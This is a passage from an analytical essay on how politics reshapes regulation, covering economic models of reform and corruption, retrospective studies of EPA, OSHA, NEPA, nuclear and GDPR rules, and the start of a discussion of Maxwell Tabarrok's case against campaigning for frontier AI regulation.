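Suppose *x*₁ measures how far a reform goes, from 0 for no change to 1 for completely removing a market failure. Today's welfare is −(*x*₁ − 1)², which is highest at 1. The reform also strengthens an industry that will ask for favours tomorrow. Those favours are *x*₂ = *k* × *x*₁, and they make tomorrow's welfare −*x*₂². Total welfare is then

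−(*x*₁ − 1)² − *k*²*x*₁²

which is highest when *x*₁ = 1/(1 + *k*²). The number *k* measures the strength of the political response.

| *k* | Best *x*₁ | Welfare at the best *x*₁ | Welfare with the full reform | Welfare with no reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −4 | −1 |

When *k* is 1, the full reform leaves the total loss at 1, the same as no reform. Half the reform cuts the loss to 0.5, because it brings three-quarters of the immediate benefit and only a quarter of the later damage. When *k* is 2, the total loss under the full reform is four times as large as with no reform, but a small reform is still better than none.

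This version optimistically assumes that tomorrow's policy will be ideal if the government does nothing today. Suppose instead that the industry will get favours of size 1 in any case, so that *x*₂ = 1 + *k* × *x*₁. The best *x*₁ is then (1 − *k*)/(1 + *k*²). If *k* is 1, this is zero, and the government should leave the market failure alone. If *k* is 0.5, the government should go 40% of the way to correcting it. But if the reform weakens the industry, *k* is negative, and at −0.5 the best *x*₁ is 1.2. The government should then go further than today's welfare alone would justify, because a weaker industry will also get smaller favours tomorrow.

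The sign of *k* distinguishes Acemoglu and Robinson's argument from the theorem of the second best, which implies that a partial reform may backfire but doesn't identify which reforms to worry about. They single out reforms that strengthen already dominant groups or weaken the groups that hold them in check. For example, a safety rule that only the largest AI developers could afford to follow would deserve extra scrutiny. It could still pass that scrutiny, since Acemoglu and Robinson explicitly reject a general bias against good economic policy.

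### Unions, miners and banks

Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is a trade union that uses its monopoly power to raise its members' wages. Most economists would advise the government to limit that power, and Acemoglu and Robinson agree that this is sometimes right. But higher wages are one of the main reasons people join unions. If unions can't raise wages, they lose members, and with them the ability to fund parties and organise protests. Unions helped to bring democracy to much of Western Europe, and later opposed communist rule in Poland and apartheid in South Africa. The Brazilian Workers' Party grew out of a truck-factory strike over pay and then helped to force the military from power. A government that corrected the wage distortion might therefore remove a check on employers and political elites, and end up with worse distortions elsewhere.

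Acemoglu and Robinson cite research showing that union membership responds to government policy. They are more tentative about the effects of American unions' decline, and call it speculative that it contributed to soaring executive pay and rapid financial deregulation. The argument also depends on which group dominates politics, so it would favour weakening a union that already controlled the government.

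Their comparison of two mining booms has a similar structure. Letting anyone dig for gold or diamonds is inefficient, because each miner leaves less for the others, and the textbook solution is to give one large company exclusive rights. The colonial government of Sierra Leone did roughly that with diamonds in 1935. The company recovered nearly all the diamonds in the ground it worked and paid more to the government than small diggers would have. In Australia, the colonial authorities let anyone mine for gold with a licence that cost 30 shillings a month. The diggers resented the fee, organised against it, and demanded the vote. After armed police stormed their stockade in 1854, killing about 30 of them, the government cut the fee to a pound a year and gave holders of a yearly licence the right to vote. Eight diggers joined Victoria's legislature in 1855. The next year it adopted the secret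 ballot by 33 votes to 25, and the vote would have been tied without the eight diggers, who all voted in favour.

In Sierra Leone, chiefs and other elites led the independence movement, helped the company enforce its monopoly and took a share through taxes. One-party rule followed. The two countries differed in many other ways, as the authors acknowledge, so we can't tell from the comparison how much mining rights contributed to their different outcomes. It does show that the efficient way to extract a mineral may not be the best way.

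American banking is closer to the quadratic example because deregulation seems to have had benefits. Studies found that lifting some restrictions on banks' expansion increased local economic growth. Between 1980 and 2005, though, financial companies' profits grew by 800% after inflation, compared with 250% for other companies. Their political donations rose from $61 million in 1990 to $260 million in 2006. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this growing influence helped keep new and riskier financial products unregulated before the crisis of 2007–2008. But they also mention officials moving between Wall Street and Washington, and academic work that seemed to support deregulation. The profit and donation figures show that the industry became richer and more politically active, but they don't measure how much this changed policy.

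A reform can also fail by taking too much from the people who keep a government in power. Ghana's prime minister, Kofi Busia, inherited an overvalued currency and price controls that kept food cheap in the cities. Under pressure from the International Monetary Fund, he devalued the currency by 44% in December 1971. Riots followed, and within about two weeks the army overthrew him and reversed the devaluation. An economist who compared only the two exchange rates would not have foreseen that Ghana would lose both the reform and its elected government.

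### Inspectors who take bribes

Politics can also undermine a rule without any change in the law, if the officials who enforce it can be bribed. Acemoglu and Verdier (2000), in *The Choice between Market Failures and Corruption*, ask when a government that cares only about welfare should still intervene.

In their model, each business produces *y* and uses either a bad technology or a good one, which costs its owner an extra *e*. The good technology benefits everybody, as cleaner production would. The benefit is *β* per person if all businesses use it. Owners ignore this externality, so nobody uses the good technology unless the government intervenes. The government can tax the bad technology and subsidise the good one, but it needs inspectors to find out who uses which. Each inspector checks one business and can't run a business of their own. The government can't fine a business more than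 it produces, so it can't use fewer inspectors and threaten enormous fines instead.

If inspectors are honest, the government should intervene when

*β* > *e* + √(*ye*)

With *y* at 4 and *e* at 1, the benefit has to exceed 3. The good technology costs only 1, and the other 2 comes from the inspectors' lost output.

Now suppose an inspector can threaten to report a good business as bad, or offer to report a bad one as good. The bribe is a share *σ* of what the report is worth to the owner, which is the tax plus the subsidy. The government catches a corrupt inspector with probability *q* and takes everything he has. To keep inspectors honest, it has to pay them so well that they won't risk losing their income. At intermediate levels of output, it should then intervene only when

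*β* > 2*e* + *eσ*(1 − *q*)/*q*

If inspectors can demand the full value of the report and the government catches one in three, the benefit has to exceed 4. The table shows total welfare for two values of *β*, using the same figures for output and cost.

| | *β* = 3.5 | *β* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the good technology, without inspectors | 6.5 | 8 |
| No intervention | 4 | 4 |
| Intervention with honest inspectors | 4.33 | 5.33 |
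| Intervention with corruptible inspectors | 3.71 | 4.57 |

The possibility of bribery reverses the conclusion at 3.5 but not at 5, even though intervention at 5 achieves only about a seventh of the gain that a fully informed planner could.

The government also responds to the threat of bribery by hiring more inspectors. In this example, inspectors grow from 33% to 43% of the population, and their pay rises from 2 to 2.67. (These shares are unrealistically high because each inspector visits only one business.) More inspections make owners more likely to be caught, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter them, and a smaller penalty means smaller bribes. In the model, hiring more inspectors and paying them more is the cheapest way to make the rule work, though someone who saw only the growing staff and generous pay might suspect the empire-building that Wolf described.

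In a further version, some inspectors are harder to catch than others. If paying everyone enough to deter the most skilful bribe-takers costs more than the bribery, the best policy tolerates some of it. A corruption scandal therefore doesn't prove that we'd be better off without the agency. Acemoglu and Verdier limit this defence to cases where corruption is rare and the market failure is serious. They think it might fit military procurement in rich countries, but not the widespread bribery around business licences in Lima.

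The model's government wants only to increase welfare and can set taxes, subsidies and pay accordingly. The result therefore helps answer whether honest legislators should trust an imperfect agency, but it doesn't help someone who thinks the legislators are the problem. The paper calls its analysis "clearly special" for this reason.

### Private disorder and state abuse

In *The New Comparative Economics*, Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues consider a wider choice than whether to intervene, because people can lose their property or their lives both to private parties and to the state. Private parties can cause these losses through theft, fraud, dangerous products or monopoly pricing, which they call disorder. The state can cause them through confiscation, harassment or officials who help a favoured firm keep out competitors, which they call dictatorship, even in a democracy. A state with more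 power to prevent disorder also has more power to abuse.

A society can control business in four main ways, in order of increasing state power: market discipline, private lawsuits, regulation and state ownership. For example, a company that sells shares might tell investors the truth to protect its reputation, because they could sue, or because a regulator inspects its accounts. Or the state could take over the selling of shares. These methods can also be combined. A law can specify what a company must disclose but leave investors to enforce it in court. A judge then has to check whether the company disclosed a particular fact, which is easier than deciding whether it was negligent, and harder for a bribed judge to fudge.

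Each method leaves some losses from disorder and some from state abuse. A society's institutional possibility frontier is the curve showing the least disorder it can have at each level of state abuse. The most efficient method is the one with the smallest total loss, even if another method leaves less disorder or less abuse.

Djankov and colleagues apply this to the rise of American regulation between 1887 and 1917. Before the Civil War, they argue, private lawsuits controlled business fairly well because neither side was much more powerful than the other. Then railways and other large companies began injuring workers and passengers on a new scale, and they could hire better lawyers or bribe judges. The hypothetical losses below show how this could change which method is best.

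| Method | Disorder + state abuse before | Total before | Disorder + state abuse after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market discipline | 60 + 0 | 60 | 120 + 0 | 120 |
| Private lawsuits | 30 + 10 | 40 | 80 + 10 | 90 |
| Regulation | 18 + 25 | 43 | 40 + 25 | 65 |
| State ownership | 12 + 60 | 72 | 25 + 60 | 85 |

The change makes regulation the best option instead of lawsuits. The relevant comparison is between the two under the new conditions, where regulation leaves a total loss of 65 and lawsuits would have left 90. Someone who instead compared the periods before and after the change would find that disorder had risen from 30 to 40 and state abuse from 10 to 25, and might blame the regulators for both. Even if Stigler is right that regulation brought more capture, the reformers could still have made the better choice.

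The frontier also differs between countries. Its position depends on what the authors call civic capital, a society's capacity to get its members to cooperate, which they trace to factors such as education, culture and history. A country with little civic capital will have bad courts as well as bad regulators, so knowing that its regulators are bad doesn't settle whether to use them or the courts. That choice depends more on the frontier's slope. Where the press is free and government is open, extra state power leads to less abuse than it would elsewhere, so regulation is more attractive. Regulation is less attractive in industries where competition already works well. For example, the authors see little need to regulate the entry of new firms into competitive markets.

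Nobody has drawn such a frontier from data for the American case. The historical facts make the story plausible, but inferring that regulation was efficient because the country chose it would be circular. Djankov and colleagues don't claim that countries always choose well. Conquerors imposed legal systems on colonies with quite different problems, and politicians choose institutions that keep them in power. Given good estimates of the losses, the framework can show which choice is worth making, but it can't predict whether anyone will make it.

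### When a crude rule beats a clever one

Economists usually prefer flexible policies to uniform ones, because a flexible policy lets the government require more from firms that can clean up cheaply. But a firm knows its own costs better than the government does, and the government generally has to leave low-cost firms some extra profit to get them to reveal their costs. Whoever designs the scheme can therefore influence how much profit each firm gets.

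Boyer and Laffont (1999), in *Toward a Political Theory of the Emergence of Environmental Incentive Regulation*, consider a constitution that can't specify everything in advance and so leaves some decisions to whichever politicians hold office. They find that restricting the policies politicians can use may be worthwhile, even though it looks inefficient in ordinary economic terms, because it limits politicians' ability to hand out profits.

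A simple calculation, separate from their model, shows how the choice between a uniform and a flexible policy can depend on who runs it. Suppose the ideal cut in pollution is 8 tonnes at one plant and 12 at another, and the loss at each plant is the square of the difference between its actual and ideal cuts. A uniform cut of 10 tonnes causes a loss of 4 per plant. A flexible policy run honestly causes no loss. But if a party friendly to the industry takes 3 tonnes off each plant's target, the flexible policy causes a loss of 9 per plant, and the uniform rule is better.

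If the friendly party governs only a third of the time, the flexible policy's average loss is 3, which is again lower than the uniform rule's. The two policies have equal average losses when the party governs 44% of the time. The uniform rule becomes less attractive the more the plants differ, and more attractive the bigger the favours. Two economists could therefore agree about pollution but disagree about whether to allow exemptions.

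The calculation assumes that the industry can't change the uniform rule. If the industry gets the uniform cut reduced to 7 tonnes, the losses at the two plants are 1 and 25. The average is 13, worse than under a flexible policy with favours. A uniform rule helps only if changing it is harder than granting an exemption, perhaps because a change requires a public vote. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati also object that ordinary politics shapes constitutions too.

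In a later model, Boyer treats a captured agency as one that values firms' profits too highly, much as Peltzman's regulator did. Regulation by such an agency may do better or worse than making firms pay for all the harm they cause, so here too, knowing that an agency is captured isn't enough to choose between the two.

### Williamson's test

These models rule out policies that would be better only if people behaved differently. The economist Oliver Williamson proposed a similar general test, the remediableness criterion, in *The Mechanisms of Governance* (1996). He argued that we should presume an existing practice is efficient unless somebody can describe a feasible alternative and put it in place with a net gain.

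The test is stricter than Demsetz's demand to compare real institutions with each other. A critic who points to a better institution in another country must also show how to move to it from the current one, and count the cost of moving. This could help with a problem that Cole calls cycling, in which a market failure leads to a government solution, the government fails in turn, and people call for the market again.

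Suppose a reform would bring consumers 100 a year and cost a lobby 40, and the lobby is strong enough to block it. If the government can promise the lobby 50 a year out of the gains, both consumers and the lobby benefit, so the existing practice fails Williamson's test. But if the lobby expects the next government to cancel the payments, it will refuse the deal and block the reform. Unless someone finds a more believable way to pay the lobby, the existing practice passes the test, even though it forgoes a net gain of 60 a year.

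The main objection is that the test can excuse any status quo whose beneficiaries are powerful enough, as Demsetz's free-lunch argument can when taken too far. Sierra Leone under Siaka Stevens, who took power in 1968, is an extreme case. The state marketing board paid farmers as little as 40% of world prices for their crops, and Stevens used jobs and other favours to buy support. International lenders later demanded reforms that deprived his successor of money for such favours. According to research that Acemoglu and Robinson cite, he turned to force instead, which helped to cause a ten-year civil war. If every available reform would have led to war, the test would count the marketing board as efficient, which seems perverse.

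Williamson's defenders can point out that he proposed only a presumption, which a critic can rebut. They can also say that "efficient" here means only that no one currently has a better option. That is useful for an adviser to know, but it describes the options and the people who control them, and doesn't imply that the practice is good. It can also change quickly. American trucking regulation was wasteful all along, but by this test it was presumably efficient in 1971, when Congress wouldn't touch it, and inefficient by 1980, when Congress had shown that it could be undone.

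Reporting the two findings separately is safer. An adviser can tell a minister that a policy wastes 60 a year and that a particular lobby would block its repeal. The minister may be unable to act on this, but a journalist or party leader who hears the same advice might weaken the lobby. If the adviser had reported only that the policy was efficient, none of them would have had a reason to challenge the lobby.

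### Measuring the response

All these models depend on how people with power would respond to a policy, which economists have rarely measured. Acemoglu and Robinson describe the mechanisms in their paper as "mainly illustrative" and call for more systematic evidence. Djankov and colleagues conclude that only empirical work can establish which institution suits a particular country or industry. To use the bribery model, a government would have to know what share of corrupt officials it catches, which is hard to estimate because it mostly learns of corruption by catching it.

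Even rough measurements would help, because the best policy can be very sensitive to the quantities being measured. In the first version of the reform example, *k* combines two effects: how much the reform strengthens the industry, and how much policy changes when the industry gets stronger. Suppose an economist estimates both at 1, but each could be anywhere from half to double that. Then *k* could be anywhere from 0.25 to 4, and the best reform could go anywhere from 94% of the way down to 6%.

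Using the average value of *k* doesn't solve the problem. If *k* is equally likely to be 0 or 2, its average is 1, and using that average would mean going halfway. The best choice is to go a third of the way, because the damage grows with the square of the political response, so the case where *k* is 2 counts for more than it does in the average.

It's also hard to learn *k* from past reforms. Politicians tend to attempt the reforms they expect to survive, so the record may understate how badly the others would have gone. Policy changes that follow a reform may also have other causes, as with American banking. A better study would compare similar places where one adopted a reform for reasons unrelated to local politics, and follow the laws they passed over the next decade or two. It would also have to cover more than the policy the reform targeted, because politicians who lose one way of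 rewarding their supporters can create another, which Acemoglu, Robinson and two co-authors called a "seesaw effect" in a 2008 study of central banks. A researcher who looked only at the central bank would count such a reform as a success.

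## How regulations outside AI have departed from their designs

Such studies are rare, so nobody can say in general how much politics changes a policy over decades. Researchers have more often measured the narrower gap between what an agency predicted when it issued a rule and what happened afterwards.

### Predictions and results

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared regulators' forecasts for 28 rules, mostly American rules on pollution and workplace safety, with later studies of the same rules. The regulators overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3. This doesn't fit the theory that agencies play down costs so that they can regulate more.

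An earlier version, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), breaks down the errors for 25 rules. It counts a forecast as accurate if the later figure fell within 25% of it or inside the regulator's own margin of error.

| Forecast of | About right | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution or exposure removed | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
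| Cost per unit removed | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

A rule can cost less than expected because firms find a cheap way to comply, or because they don't comply. Before American officials limited the toxic chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, they heard that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers adapted and only three were destroyed. A 1976 standard for coke ovens from OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, also cost far less than forecast, but mainly because firms didn't fully comply, so workers got less protection.

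For EPA and OSHA, forecasts of the cost per unit were too low about as often as they were too high. The big overestimates were for rules that used permit trading or charges and let firms choose how to cut pollution. Regulators overestimated the costs of seven of the eight rules of this kind. Harrington and colleagues also suspect that agencies sometimes soften a rule at the last minute without updating the estimate, and that industry complains about estimates that are too low while nobody has much reason to complain about estimates that are too high.

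In the first worked example, politics made the invented AI rule weaker and more expensive, whereas the real rules tended to be weaker and cheaper than forecast. If the AI rule had followed that pattern, it might have cut harm by 50% instead of the planned 70%, at a cost of 15 instead of 20. The total loss would then have been 65, against 100 with no rule. The studies count only direct costs. Some economic models put the long-run cost to society 30–50% higher, which would raise the total to at most about 72.

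A bigger problem with applying these results to a bill is that the comparison starts when an agency issues a rule, so the forecast already includes whatever lobbies won in Congress or during drafting. The studies also examine one rule at a time, while people who think governments underestimate costs usually have whole programmes in mind, such as Superfund, which began as a plan to clean up a few notorious waste sites and grew enormously. The studies don't measure how often a legislature passes a bill intact, or how often it later widens a narrow one.

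Later reviews make the direction of the errors less certain. In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (2021), Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton collected 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules, but could judge the total cost of only three of the rules. EPA's forecast was too high for two and about right for the other, and even these judgments rest on partial data. The paper draws no conclusion about whether rules generally cost more or less than EPA predicts.

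They are more confident that EPA predicts firms' behavior poorly. For nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in substantially different ways than EPA expected. For example, EPA thought most car plants would install expensive equipment to capture paint fumes, but the manufacturers reformulated the paint. In the published version, *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023), the most common sources of error are missed innovation and inaccurate forecasts of the no-action baseline, meaning what would have happened without the rule.

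Resources for the Future, a research institute, also commissioned nine case studies of past regulation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, summed up the findings as "Regulators generally bungle their estimates." Of 22 forecasts of benefits, ten were too high by at least 25%, six were too low and six were about right. In one case study, Randall Lutter found no detectable effect from a rule meant to keep salmonella out of eggs. But the researchers also found that regulators had overestimated costs in ten of the twelve cases they could judge, so both critics and supporters of regulation can cite the findings.

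### Winston's harsher verdict

Winston (2006), in *Government Failure versus Market Failure*, covers a much wider range of policies, including antitrust, price regulation, safety rules and public services. He concludes from decades of published research that government failure costs Americans hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and perhaps considerably more than market failure does. He also looked for successes but found few. In a later book, *Market Corrections Not Government Interventions*, he argues that the failures have persisted.

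Winston's assessment is harsh partly because of the baseline he chose. He can count an intervention that does more good than harm as a failure if another policy could have produced significantly larger net benefits.

The losses in Winston's summary table that have an annual dollar figure total $66–82 billion in 2000 prices. Tariffs, import quotas and farm price supports account for $15–30 billion of this. These policies correct no obvious market failure, so Americans could recover most of that money by dropping them. The other $51 billion comes from inefficient pricing and investment in roads, airports and public transport. That figure measures how far public services fall short of efficient ones, and doesn't imply that the country would be better off without public roads. Winston says researchers haven't established whether privatisation would do better.

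Many of the other entries record only that a policy raises prices or firms' costs. Winston also treats some important possible benefits as unproven because nobody has measured them, such as the price-fixing that antitrust law deters and the harmful drugs that never reach the market. Someone who expects those benefits to be large could accept every number in the table and still reject the conclusion.

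Winston does praise well-designed emissions trading, which is also a favourite example of people who defend regulation.

### Lead, ozone and sulphur

EPA began limiting lead in petrol in the 1970s, and in the mid-1980s it cut the limit from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1. Refiners could trade lead allowances or save them for later. EPA had expected refiners to need two or three years to plan for one alternative technique, but some adopted it within that time. James Pirkle and colleagues reported in 1994 that the average level of lead in Americans' blood had fallen by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. Food companies had also stopped using lead solder in cans, so the reduction of lead in petrol doesn't explain the whole fall, though it probably explains most of it.

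The history of leaded petrol also gives public-choice scholars some evidence. Companies had been adding lead since the 1920s, despite early warnings from doctors, and small refiners had looser limits for years. The phase-out was also easier because lead ruins catalytic converters, so new cars needed unleaded petrol anyway.

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. They later tightened the treaty to phase out CFCs. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

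Substitutes appeared faster than analysts expected. In 1986 nobody had a commercial process for making HFC-134a, but from 1991 most new American cars used it in their air conditioners. DuPont held patents on several promising substitutes and may have seen the phase-out as a chance to gain market share, which would make it a bootlegger in Yandle's sense. The main dispute is over how much the treaty added at first. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts were roughly what countries would have made out of self-interest.

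Whether EPA predicted the cost correctly depends on which estimate is judged. Its 1986 estimate was generally too high, and its 1988 revision was more accurate. Harrington and colleagues use the 1986 estimate because it influenced the American decision to sign the treaty. Fraas and colleagues, who consider only final rules, call the 1988 forecast relatively accurate for the early years.

The US Clean Air Act has the largest estimated benefits of these cases. In 1997, EPA put the benefits of its first twenty years at about $22 trillion and the costs at about half a trillion. But EPA's no-action baseline assumed, implausibly, that pollution controls would have stayed as they were in 1970, with no new measures by states or cities. Still, if three-quarters of the benefit would have come anyway, the rest would be worth more than ten times the full cost, so a more realistic baseline probably wouldn't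 change the conclusion that the benefits exceeded the costs.

In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to cap sulphur dioxide from power stations and let them trade permits to emit it. EPA predicted annual costs of $700 million to $1.5 billion, and the actual figure in the first two years was $700–900 million. Over a longer period, the cost per ton was probably lower than EPA had expected. Supporters of the program compare permit prices of $75 in 1997 and about $150 in early 1999 with industry's early cost estimates, which went as high as $1,500 a ton and were much less accurate than EPA's forecast.

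Trading gave power companies a reason to look for cheap cuts, and they found that older boilers could burn far more low-sulphur coal than engineers had thought. But railway deregulation and other outside changes would have removed about two million tons of sulphur dioxide without the programme. (Deregulating the railways was on the agenda that Peltzman saw die in 1971.)

The benefits also departed from the design. Congress mainly wanted to protect lakes and forests from acid rain, but Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins pointed out in 2013 that most of the gains came from people breathing fewer fine particles. Trading itself worked against those health gains, because permits moved from the West to the more crowded East. Ron Chan and colleagues estimated that damage to health in 2002 would have been several billion dollars lower if the plants hadn't traded. Their estimate compares the programme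 with the same cap without trading, so the programme as a whole could still be well worth having.

### Environmental review and nuclear power

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in 1970, requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them, but it sets no limit on pollution. In 1971 a federal court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant, that judges could strictly enforce the study requirement. Opponents of a project could then sue over gaps in the study, so agencies wrote longer ones. According to the White House Council on Environmental Quality, a full environmental impact statement took four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018.

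Clean energy projects are also challenged under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson, in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2023), found that nearly two-thirds of the solar projects in their sample had faced a lawsuit, a higher rate than for pipelines. Few people in 1970 would have expected an environmental law to have this effect.

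We can't tell from these figures how much clean energy the law has prevented. Fewer than 1% of federal reviews require a full statement, so the sample consists of unusually large or contentious projects. Local zoning and queues for grid connections also cause delays, and some states have their own review laws. NEPA also slows coal mines, and it sometimes leads an agency to choose a less damaging design. To estimate its net effect, a researcher would need to know what agencies would have built without it and how much damage those projects would have done.

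It is also unclear how much regulation raised the cost of building nuclear reactors in the United States. Reactors became several times more expensive to build between the late 1960s and the 1980s, while regulators added safety requirements, sometimes during construction. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020) that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase.

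Regulators may still be partly responsible, because a rule that changes during construction can leave workers idle while engineers redraw the plans, and the cost is then recorded as supervision. But Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in 2016 that construction costs in South Korea stayed stable or fell as it built more reactors. South Korea also regulates nuclear safety, so having a regulator doesn't seem to make soaring costs inevitable.

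US nuclear regulation looks like a success if judged by deaths from reactor accidents. A social planner would also count deaths from the smoke of coal plants that utilities ran instead of reactors. The public blames a nuclear regulator for an accident but rarely for smoke from coal plants it doesn't regulate, so the regulator has little reason to give the two risks equal weight.

### Europe's data-protection law

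The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the closest of these cases to AI rules. It restricts how organisations collect and use personal data, with fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reports that economists have mostly, but not always, found that the GDPR harms firms.

The GDPR seems to have hurt small firms most. Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente estimated in 2022 that the law cut profits by 8% and sales by 2% among companies that sold to Europeans. The effect on small technology companies' profits was almost twice the average, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that about a third disappeared and half as many new ones appeared.

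*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) tracks visits to 6,387 websites. Weekly visits were 4.9% lower three months after the law took effect and 10% lower after 18 months. The smallest sites and sites that people visit for pleasure lost the most, though nearly a quarter of sites had significant gains. The decline deepened with enforcement rather than with the compliance deadline, so an analyst who modelled only the text of the law would have got the timing wrong.

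The market for tracking and advertising technology also became more concentrated. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside suppliers just after the law took effect, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Websites seem to have dropped small suppliers first. By the end of 2018, they were using as many suppliers as before. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* presents the evidence as worrying for start-ups, innovation and competition.

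Some of these costs are hard to separate from what the law was meant to achieve. Mert Demirer and colleagues estimated that European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms two years after the law took effect. This is a loss for a company that needs data to design products, but the EU wanted companies to keep less personal data, so some of the difference is also a sign of success. We can't say whether the law did more good than harm without putting a value on the privacy that people gained.

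Researchers have hardly begun to do that. Johnson found some objective improvements in privacy and some useful surveys, but calls the effect on consumers' welfare "elusive". Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, criticize official reviews for relying on partial measures or on people's perceptions. After two years, the European Commission declared the GDPR an overall success, citing a survey of public awareness and counts of the authorities' actions. An article in *Wired* called it a failure, citing resolved cases and fines. Neither set of figures measures how much less often companies misuse people's data.

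Even the measured costs are uncertain. A good comparison group is hard to find, because many companies outside Europe also have to comply when they serve Europeans. The law also affects researchers' data, since a person who refuses tracking may drop out of the statistics without using the web any less.

### Choosing a reference class

An analyst can predict how a new rule will turn out by looking at how similar rules, called the reference class, have turned out. The prediction depends heavily on which rules the analyst includes. Suppose that out of 100 rules, 20 do a lot of good, 20 do harm and 60 achieve a little. A supporter could accurately describe the 20 successes and a critic the 20 harmful rules, and readers of either account would badly misjudge the average rule.

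The systematic studies have a milder version of this problem. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 study used permit trading or charges, although such rules are a tiny fraction of all regulation. Harrington and colleagues explain that data on these rules are easier to get, and that economists are especially interested in them because they see the approach as their own. The researchers also consulted more than 50 experts. Some were sure that good evidence existed for particular rules, but for several of those rules the researchers couldn't find it.

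The way governments select rules can also create a bias. Suppose ten proposals would each bring benefits of 100, and an agency forecasts 130 for five of them and 70 for the other five. Its forecasts are right on average. But if it issues only rules with forecast benefits above 110, every rule it issues will bring smaller benefits than forecast. A researcher who studied only those rules might conclude that the agency exaggerates, when it had only picked the proposals it was too optimistic about.

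People who draw lessons from the successes often mention three features: a target officials can measure, few regulated firms, and an available substitute for whatever the rule restricts. The table shows how these features apply to four of the cases above and two American programmes. The Renewable Fuel Standard requires fuel companies to use rising amounts of biofuel, and the vehicle programme requires drivers to have their exhaust tested.

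| Rule | Measurable target | Who had to comply | Substitute available at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in petrol | Lead per gallon | Refiners | Yes | Large fall in lead in people's blood |
| CFCs | Tons produced | A few chemical companies | Only for some uses | Production almost ended |
| Sulphur trading | Tons emitted | Power stations | Yes | Cuts at or below EPA's forecast cost |
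| Renewable Fuel Standard | Gallons of each fuel | Refiners and importers | Not for the most advanced fuel | EPA had to revise its targets |
| Vehicle inspection | Exhaust tests | Millions of drivers | Repairs, often short-lived | Much smaller cuts than forecast |
| GDPR | None for privacy itself | Most organisations holding personal data | Few for targeted advertising | Less data stored, privacy gains mostly unmeasured |

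The pattern is plausible because officials can check a few hundred refineries more easily than millions of cars, and firms fight a rule less when compliance is cheap. But the Renewable Fuel Standard suggests that a measurable target and a small number of firms aren't enough. EPA counted on companies to make large volumes of ethanol from grasses and farm waste, but the companies never did so at commercial scale.

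Two of OSHA's rules also suggest that substitutes matter. Within a year after OSHA limited vinyl chloride, industry had a new process that greatly reduced workers' exposure. When OSHA limited lead in workplaces, the new technologies it had hoped for never arrived. Employers relied mainly on protective gear, and the air in plants still contained extremely high levels of lead several years later.

But this is weak evidence. Six cases are too few to separate three features that tend to occur together, and people picked out the features after they knew the results. A measurable target also makes success easier to prove, so some rules without one may have worked better than anybody can show. It's also hard to know in advance whether a substitute will be available. An analyst filling in the table in 1986 would have written "no" for car air conditioners, because nobody could yet make HFC-134a commercially.

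A better test would sort a large number of rules by these features before anyone looked at how they had turned out. Resources for the Future planned to reduce this kind of bias by studying entire classes of regulation, such as all of EPA's air-toxics standards under one section of the Clean Air Act. It dropped the plan because of data problems and chose its case studies from researchers' proposals instead.

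## The argument over whether to campaign for frontier AI regulation

Without a test like that, people who argue about AI rules choose their own examples. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok chose environmental review and nuclear power. He accepts that AI may be dangerous and that competition may push companies to develop it too fast. But he thinks people who worry about this are too quick to call for government control, because governments have incentives that could make the danger worse. Seven weeks earlier, he had published a more general essay, *Don't Endorse the Idea of Market Failure*.

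### Tabarrok's premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Governments give little weight to harm that falls abroad or after the next election, and most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall there.
2. They want AI for their own armies and police, and rules for private developers won't stop them from getting it.
3. In ordinary policy, they protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense.
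4. Even if campaigners get the law they ask for, these incentives can later turn it to other ends.

Tabarrok concludes that advocates can't justify a bigger role for government just by showing that AI companies endanger the world. This is the public-choice argument applied to AI, except for the fourth premise, which is aimed at campaigners who already know that governments are imperfect and hope to push them in a better direction.

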